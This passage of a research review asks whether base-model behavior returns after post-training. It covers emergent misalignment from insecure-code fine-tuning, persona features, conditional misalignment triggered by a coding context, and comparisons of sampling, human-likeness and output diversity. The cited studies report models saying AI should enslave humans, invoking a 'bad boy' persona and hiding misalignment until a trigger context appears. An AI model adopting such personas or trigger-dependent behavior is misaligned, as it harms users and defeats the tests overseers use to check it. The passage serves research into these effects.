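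The general web style is weaker evidence that the original habit survived, because training the adapter on web documents could have taught the model that style either way. Morris reasoned that if most of the pretrained knowledge is still present, a small update should be enough to bring back base-model behavior. The success of a small update fits that reasoning, but a small update can also establish a new default.

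Morris says that he "recovered the base model's *distribution* with some error", not that he recovered the original weights. Only OpenAI can measure that error. It may not be negligible, since similar training didn't fully restore models' ability to recite text in Nasr and colleagues' experiment or to predict ordinary documents in Li and colleagues'.

Some assistant behavior remained in gpt-oss-20b-base. With its original chat template, the model can still do reasoning tasks, though less well. This ability must come from the original post-training, because the web documents wouldn't have taught it. The model also sometimes still replies like a polite chatbot when a prompt labels the speakers as a human and an assistant, but this evidence is ambiguous, since real base models can also continue a chatbot transcript.

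Morris planned to try the method on instruct models such as Qwen's. Many of these have public base versions, so researchers could compare the recovered distribution with the actual base model's and check whether the retrained model had regained anything the web documents didn't contain.

### Emergent misalignment as erosion

Further training can also make a model harmful in ways that the training examples don't show, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks answered with insecure code. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers to 20% of a set of unrelated questions, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o gave none.

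Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, argues that fine-tuning on insecure code erodes post-training and lets the base model's behavior return. He compared three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B: the base model, the instruct model, and the instruct model after this fine-tuning. The base and fine-tuned models assigned similar probabilities to an answer in which an AI wishes it could kill dangerous humans, while the instruct model assigned it a much lower probability.

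Giordani also took the average difference between the instruct and base models' activations as a direction and measured how far along it each model's activations lay. The fine-tuned model was close to the instruct model in the early layers but moved toward the base model from about layer 30.

Both results are less specific to harm than they first appear. Giordani repeated the probability comparison on nine datasets, and the table gives the average log-probability of a whole reply for four of them. A number closer to zero means a more probable reply.

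| Text | Instruct model | Base model | Fine-tuned on insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless code | −91.1 | −57.8 | −39.3 |
| Truthful answers to questions | −77.5 | −43.1 | −33.9 |
| Harmful instructions | −235.3 | −171.2 | −164.7 |
| Hostile answers to toxic questions | −711.7 | −626.8 | −635.6 |

The fine-tuned model moved toward the base model on harmless text as well, and on eight of the nine datasets it gave the replies a higher probability than the base model did. The activations showed a similar pattern on harmless and harmful text. Giordani takes this as a sign that the erosion is general, but the shift could equally be a side effect of any fine-tuning that makes the instruct model's style less narrow. Giordani didn't include a model fine-tuned on secure code, which would settle the question because Betley and colleagues found that such models don't become broadly misaligned.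 If that model moved toward the base model just as far, the movement couldn't be the cause of the misalignment.

### Emergent misalignment as a persona

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* gives the other explanation, that narrow training strengthens a "toxic persona" feature, which represents morally questionable characters. Acting as such a character makes the model more likely to produce the bad examples it is trained on, but also makes it behave badly elsewhere. The OpenAI researchers made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers by adding the feature's direction to its activations, and made such answers rarer in misaligned models by subtracting it. The change in the feature's activity also distinguished all the misaligned models from the others across the training sets they examined.

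Reasoning models provided more direct evidence. After training that rewarded bad answers, some versions of OpenAI's o3-mini referred in their chains of thought to characters other than ChatGPT, including a "bad boy" persona.

The same researchers ran the experiment on a version of GPT-4o without safety training. It wasn't broadly misaligned at first, but fine-tuning on incorrect advice made it so, to about the same degree as the ordinary version. Loss of safety training can't explain this, because the model never had any. It was still a post-trained assistant, though, so it could have lost some other part of its post-training.

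Betley and colleagues largely closed that gap by fine-tuning the Qwen2.5-Coder-32B base model, the same one Giordani used for comparison. It became misaligned after training on insecure code but not after training on secure code. Because the model had no post-training to erode, such erosion can't be necessary for emergent misalignment.

The fine-tuned base model answered every question with code, so the researchers had to embed their questions in a web application. This weakens the test, because misaligned answers in that setting are hard to distinguish from more insecure code. The researchers filtered the answers strictly and checked by hand that the remaining ones usually contained something worse than insecure code, but they advise caution about the exact rates.

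Refusals also don't fit the erosion explanation. Betley and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code typically still refuse openly harmful requests, while models trained to comply with such requests don't become broadly misaligned. If training on insecure code eroded post-training in general, refusals should be among the first behaviors lost, since Qi and colleagues largely eliminated them in six updates. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that emergent misalignment instead appears late, after the model has learned the narrow task. In one example, stopping after 8 of 40 steps preserved the coding behavior without the misalignment. Step counts aren't directly comparable between studies, however. Betley and colleagues also doubt that stopping early is a reliable remedy, because their models were still improving at the task as misalignment grew.

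### What further training leaves behind

Emergent misalignment is itself easy to reverse. The OpenAI researchers reduced its rate in GPT-4o to 0.1% by training on about 120 examples of secure code, and to 0.5% by training on correct health advice. If the quick return of a behavior shows that it survived earlier training, then the ordinary assistant behavior also survived training on insecure code.

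But misaligned behavior can also persist after further training appears to have removed it. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless replies. The model gave almost no misaligned answers in the standard test. When a system prompt about coding made the context resemble the original training, it gave a substantial number of misaligned answers to two of the eight questions.

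*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found some support for both explanations. It compared four open models fine-tuned on harmful advice with the same models fine-tuned on good advice. The harmful advice strengthened features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm and manipulation, and weakened features for refusals and the assistant's identity. Strengthening a single persona feature in Gemma 3 27B produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning. In misaligned models, strengthening some of the weakened safety features reduced misalignment about as much as suppressing the harmful ones.

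The weaker assistant features are consistent with a partial loss of post-training, but they don't show a return to the base model, because they would also be weaker in a model that was playing a villain. The experiments with models that had no safety training, or no post-training at all, favor the persona account over erosion as the main cause, though erosion may still add to the effect in post-trained models.

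A more decisive test would measure the persona features in the base, post-trained and misaligned models on the same questions. If erosion is the cause, the features' activity in the misaligned model should return to about the base model's level, and the two models should give harmful answers about equally often. If training has selected a particular character, the features' activity should rise well above the base model's level, and the misaligned model should be more consistently malicious than the base model.

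## Comparisons of base and post-trained models that show lasting change

Further training can restore some base-model behavior, but a person using a finished model can change only its input. Several studies have given base models and their post-trained versions the same task and found differences that prompting did not eliminate. Most of the tasks involve reproducing the range of answers that people give, which suits base models because they are trained on text from many writers. These results are the strongest evidence against easy reversion, although prompts that were not tried might still work.

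### Predicting what people decide

*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compares 120 pairs of open-weight models on 10,050 decisions that people made in repeated games. In the bargaining game, for instance, two players take turns proposing how to divide a sum of money that loses value each round. The researchers gave each model the rules and the history of a game up to the point where a person had to accept or reject an offer. They recorded the probability the model gave to each answer and measured how strongly these probabilities correlated with people's choices. In each pair, the model with the higher correlation won.

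| Task | Base model wins | Post-trained model wins |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 32 | 4 |
| Price negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Matrix games played ten times | 81 | 13 |
| Matrix games played once | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between lotteries | 28 | 62 |

Base models won 213 of the 235 comparisons in the repeated games, a ratio of 9.7 to 1. The post-trained models received prompts in their chat template, while the base models received plain text. When both received plain text, the ratio was 5 to 1, and when both received the chat template, it was 5.3 to 1. The prompt format may therefore explain some of the difference, but most of it comes from the weights.

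Changing the wording of the bargaining and negotiation prompts helped even less. Base models won 959 of 1,003 comparisons across ten wordings, including one that asked the model to predict what a human would do and others that asked it to be selfish or emotional. But the post-trained models had their chat template in all of these tests, so the researchers never tested the new wordings in plain text. The prompts also contained only the current game, with no examples of how other people had played.

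The post-trained models did better when there was no history to consider. They won on one-shot games and lotteries, and in bargaining they won 61 to 32 in the first round but lost 82 to 4 from the second round on. People's choices in the one-shot games followed textbook game theory fairly closely, and the post-trained models' predictions were closer to it than the base models'. Shapira and colleagues conclude that post-training makes models more likely to predict behavior people approve of and less likely to predict behavior such as bluffing and retaliation.

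They also argue that the relevant knowledge survives, because general forgetting would have made the post-trained models worse at everything. This rules out a uniform loss of knowledge but not a selective one. If post-training had damaged what a model knew about retaliation but not what it knew about textbook games, the results would look much the same.

### Human-likeness across model generations

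In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) found a similar difference in a much wider range of tasks. They assembled transcripts of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and measured the probability that models assigned to each person's responses. In the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 families, the base model predicted these responses better than its post-trained version in almost every comparison. The average effect was small by the usual standards of psychology, at 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-tuned models and 0.14 for reasoning models.

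The gap has grown, however, from 0.02 for instruction-tuned Qwen2 models to 0.04 for Qwen2.5, 0.13 for Qwen3 and 0.16 for Qwen3.5. The base models improved over the same period, so the newer post-trained models don't necessarily predict people worse than the older ones did. But if heavier post-training moves models further from their base models, the gap should grow.

Binz and colleagues found that post-training reduced accuracy as well as raising the loss, so it had changed which answers the models gave the highest probability. Overconfidence alone would have raised the loss without reducing accuracy. Suppose 70% of people choose option A. A model that gives A a probability of 70% has an average loss of 0.61 nats, while one that gives it 99% has a loss of 1.39. Both models give A the highest probability, so both predict the right answer 70% of the time.

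The post-trained models predicted people better without the chat template, especially in the Qwen3 family, and the gaps above are what remained after removing it. Adding details about the participant, such as age, nationality and questionnaire answers, made almost no difference for either the post-trained or the base models, so this result isn't evidence that post-training made the models harder to steer.

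Training on human data had a larger effect. Centaur, a model fine-tuned on an earlier collection of experiments, improved by an average of 0.28 standard deviations on tasks it hadn't been trained on. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) similarly reports that a model prompted to answer like an ordinary Reddit or Stack Exchange user gave less human-like replies than one trained on people's replies. As with other retrained models, it's unclear how much of the improvement was recovery and how much was new learning.

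### Sampling from a stated distribution

In Anthropic's coin-flip experiment, post-training skewed a choice that the base model had left nearly even. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, studied this kind of change directly. They told models to choose among options with given probabilities, such as 70% for A and 30% for B, and repeated each request 200 times. They then measured the total variation distance between the requested distribution P and the distribution of answers Q, which is half the sum of the differences in probability:

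TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|.

The distance is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no answers in common. A model that always answers A when the target is 70% A and 30% B has a distance of 0.3.

Averaged over five targets, the distance from the target distribution was about 0.2 for each of the three base models. Post-training raised it by 0.15 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.26 for Mistral-7B and 0.34 for Qwen2.5-7B. All three base models sampled poorly on the two targets that spread probability unevenly over five options. On the 70/30 target, the post-trained Llama was more accurate than its base model.

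In OLMo-2, the distance grew at every stage of post-training, from 0.236 in the base model to 0.321 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after reinforcement learning. Additional training does not always increase the distance. Qwen2.5-Coder, which continues pretraining from the Qwen2.5 base model on trillions of additional tokens, had a distance of 0.168, slightly lower, and so better, than the base model's 0.203.

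Jang and colleagues also varied the size of the change that post-training had made to the weights:

weights = base + α × (post-trained − base).

Setting α to 0 gives the base model, setting it to 1 gives the post-trained model, and setting it to 1.25 goes a quarter further in the same direction. The researchers used the same plain-text prompt throughout, with three example questions and answers.

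| Distance from the target at each α | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, base to supervised fine-tuning | 0.236 | 0.234 | 0.254 | 0.274 | 0.317 | 0.410 |
| Qwen2.5, base to instruct | 0.198 | 0.248 | 0.291 | 0.379 | 0.459 | 0.519 |

The return to base behavior at α = 0 is expected, because the weights there are the base model's own. The gradual rise at intermediate values of α is more informative, because it suggests that post-training shifts the model's choices by degrees instead of switching a behavior off. But the experiment changes the model's weights, so it can't show whether an input could reverse that shift.

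The experiment gives a rough estimate of how much a base-style prompt can recover. Switching the Qwen2.5 instruct model from its chat template to the plain-text prompt reduced the distance from 0.540 to 0.459, closing about a quarter of the gap to the base model. For OLMo-2 after supervised fine-tuning, the distance fell only from 0.321 to 0.317.

### Attempts to restore the spread by prompting

Other prompts did no better. GPT-4o's average distance was 0.52 on a plain request and 0.43 to 0.52 across seven attempts to correct it, which included telling the model about its bias, asking it to reason step by step, and showing it 20 examples in the right proportions. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes less probable tokens more likely, couldn't help much either. On the 70/30 target, the log-odds between the two answers were about 14.75 nats. Temperature divides the log-odds, and a 70/30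 split requires 0.85 nats, so the temperature would have to be about 17, but OpenAI's maximum is 2.

When GPT-4o instead listed 20 draws in one reply, or stated the probabilities, the average distance was only 0.03. Jang and colleagues take this to mean that the model retains knowledge of the distribution but can't sample from it. However, the prompt gave the distribution, so the model only had to restate it. The lists also came out in nearly the same order each time, unlike independent draws.

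Their test with public-opinion surveys is more convincing because the model had to supply the distribution itself. GPT-4o's estimates of how Americans had answered 100 questions differed from the real results by an average distance of 0.22. When it instead answered as 100 simulated people, the distance was 0.46. The model evidently had knowledge that its individual answers didn't express, but without GPT-4o's base model, we can't tell whether post-training had reduced that knowledge.

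In *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025) compared base and post-trained models from five model families on their knowledge of real populations, such as how rates of diabetes vary with age and income. In every family, the instruction-tuned model did as well as its base model or better. All the models scored poorly, though, so the base models had little of this knowledge to lose.

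Jang and colleagues recovered some of the missing spread by randomly changing the order of the answers and the phrasing of the survey questions, which reduced the distance for the simulated people from 0.46 to 0.36. The differences between simulated Democrats and Republicans also moved closer to the real ones, so the added variety was not just noise. But the variety came largely from using many prompts, and no single prompt restored the distribution.

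This difficulty is likely even if post-training only suppresses the base model's behavior, because a prompt can restore a distribution only if its evidence cancels the effect of post-training almost exactly. Eliciting a single behavior requires only enough evidence in its favor, and extra evidence does no harm. Suppose post-training shifted a 70/30 choice between A and B by 14 nats toward A. A prompt that supplied 14 nats toward B would restore the original split, but one that supplied 12 would leave A at 95%, and one that supplied 16 would reduce it to 24%. The failure of these prompts is therefore weaker evidence that post-training removed the base model's behavior than a failure to elicit a single behavior would be.

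Newer models also differ in how often they repeat the same answer. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 47 all 200 times, while GPT-5.4 gave its most common answer, 73, only 11% of the time.

### Diversity between replies and within them

Open-ended writing shows a similar narrowing. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, generated 16 replies to each prompt in 15 tasks and measured how much the replies differed in meaning. They compared the Olmo 3 7B base model with three lines of models trained from it. The Think models, which reason before answering, kept 38% of the base model's diversity, and nearly all of the loss came from supervised fine-tuning. The Instruct models kept 34%, and a larger share of their loss came from DPO. Models that received only reinforcement learning kept 93%, which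 fits the earlier finding that this method shifts few tokens.

Karouzos and colleagues then used a prefill to make the Think models skip their reasoning. Accuracy fell on hard tasks, but diversity didn't recover. They conclude that changes at inference time alone can't solve the problem, which is a broad conclusion to draw from one kind of prefill. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) gives that conclusion some further support. Prompts designed to elicit variety increased it, especially when the model wrote several replies in the same context, but post-trained models were still less diverse than base models. Larger post-trained models were also less diverse than smaller ones, a pattern that did not appear in the base models.

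More training can restore some of the lost diversity. The Instruct models started from a Think model that had already lost much of its diversity, and supervised fine-tuning on broader data recovered a median of 40% of what was lost. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) likewise found that additional fine-tuning could bring diversity closer to a target, whether the model started with too little or too much.

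Some of the lost diversity consisted of wrong answers, so losing it does no harm. On one set of programming problems, Karouzos and colleagues attribute only 38% of the drop in diversity to less variety among correct solutions, compared with 83% on a test of following instructions.

Post-training can also shift variety from across replies to within a single reply. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, gave Llama 2 7B and its chat version 434 questions on disputed subjects. The base model usually answered yes or no, and its answer often changed from one sample to the next. The chat model usually presented both sides in a single reply about 11 times as long. Information that appeared only in the base model's replies tended to be unhelpful. A reader who sees only one reply may therefore get more perspectives from the chat model. This shift can't explain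 the results on games and sampling, where the model has to choose a single answer.

### Why success with base models doesn't show reversion

Lake and colleagues also tried to make base models write like their chat versions. With the best prompts, the similarity between the Llama base model's replies and the chat model's was 0.33 on a set of 50 open-ended questions, compared with 0.34 between the chat model's own replies. On the disputed questions, the figures were 0.31 and 0.36. The best prompts revealed much of the answer, since they included a summary of the chat model's reply to the same question. Still, together with the results from URIAL, these results are good evidence that a base model can produce much of what an assistant writes.

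They are not evidence that an assistant can produce what a base model writes. Suppose the base model's output is a mixture:

base = w × assistant text + (1 − w) × all other text.

A prompt that raises w close to 1 makes the base model write like an assistant. This works whether post-training would later leave the model's other kinds of text intact, make them improbable or damage its ability to write them. The base model's ability to write like an assistant therefore doesn't show that a post-trained model can still write like a base model. To learn what the model can still write after post-training, researchers have to start with the post-trained model.

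Dierking and colleagues tested whether their models trained on one side of a cultural disagreement could still express the other, and the result depended on the form of the test. In multiple-choice questions, some partly trained models always chose the answer they had been trained to favor, even when instructed to choose the other, but they could still argue for the other side in their own words. With further training, the models became worse at arguing for it too.
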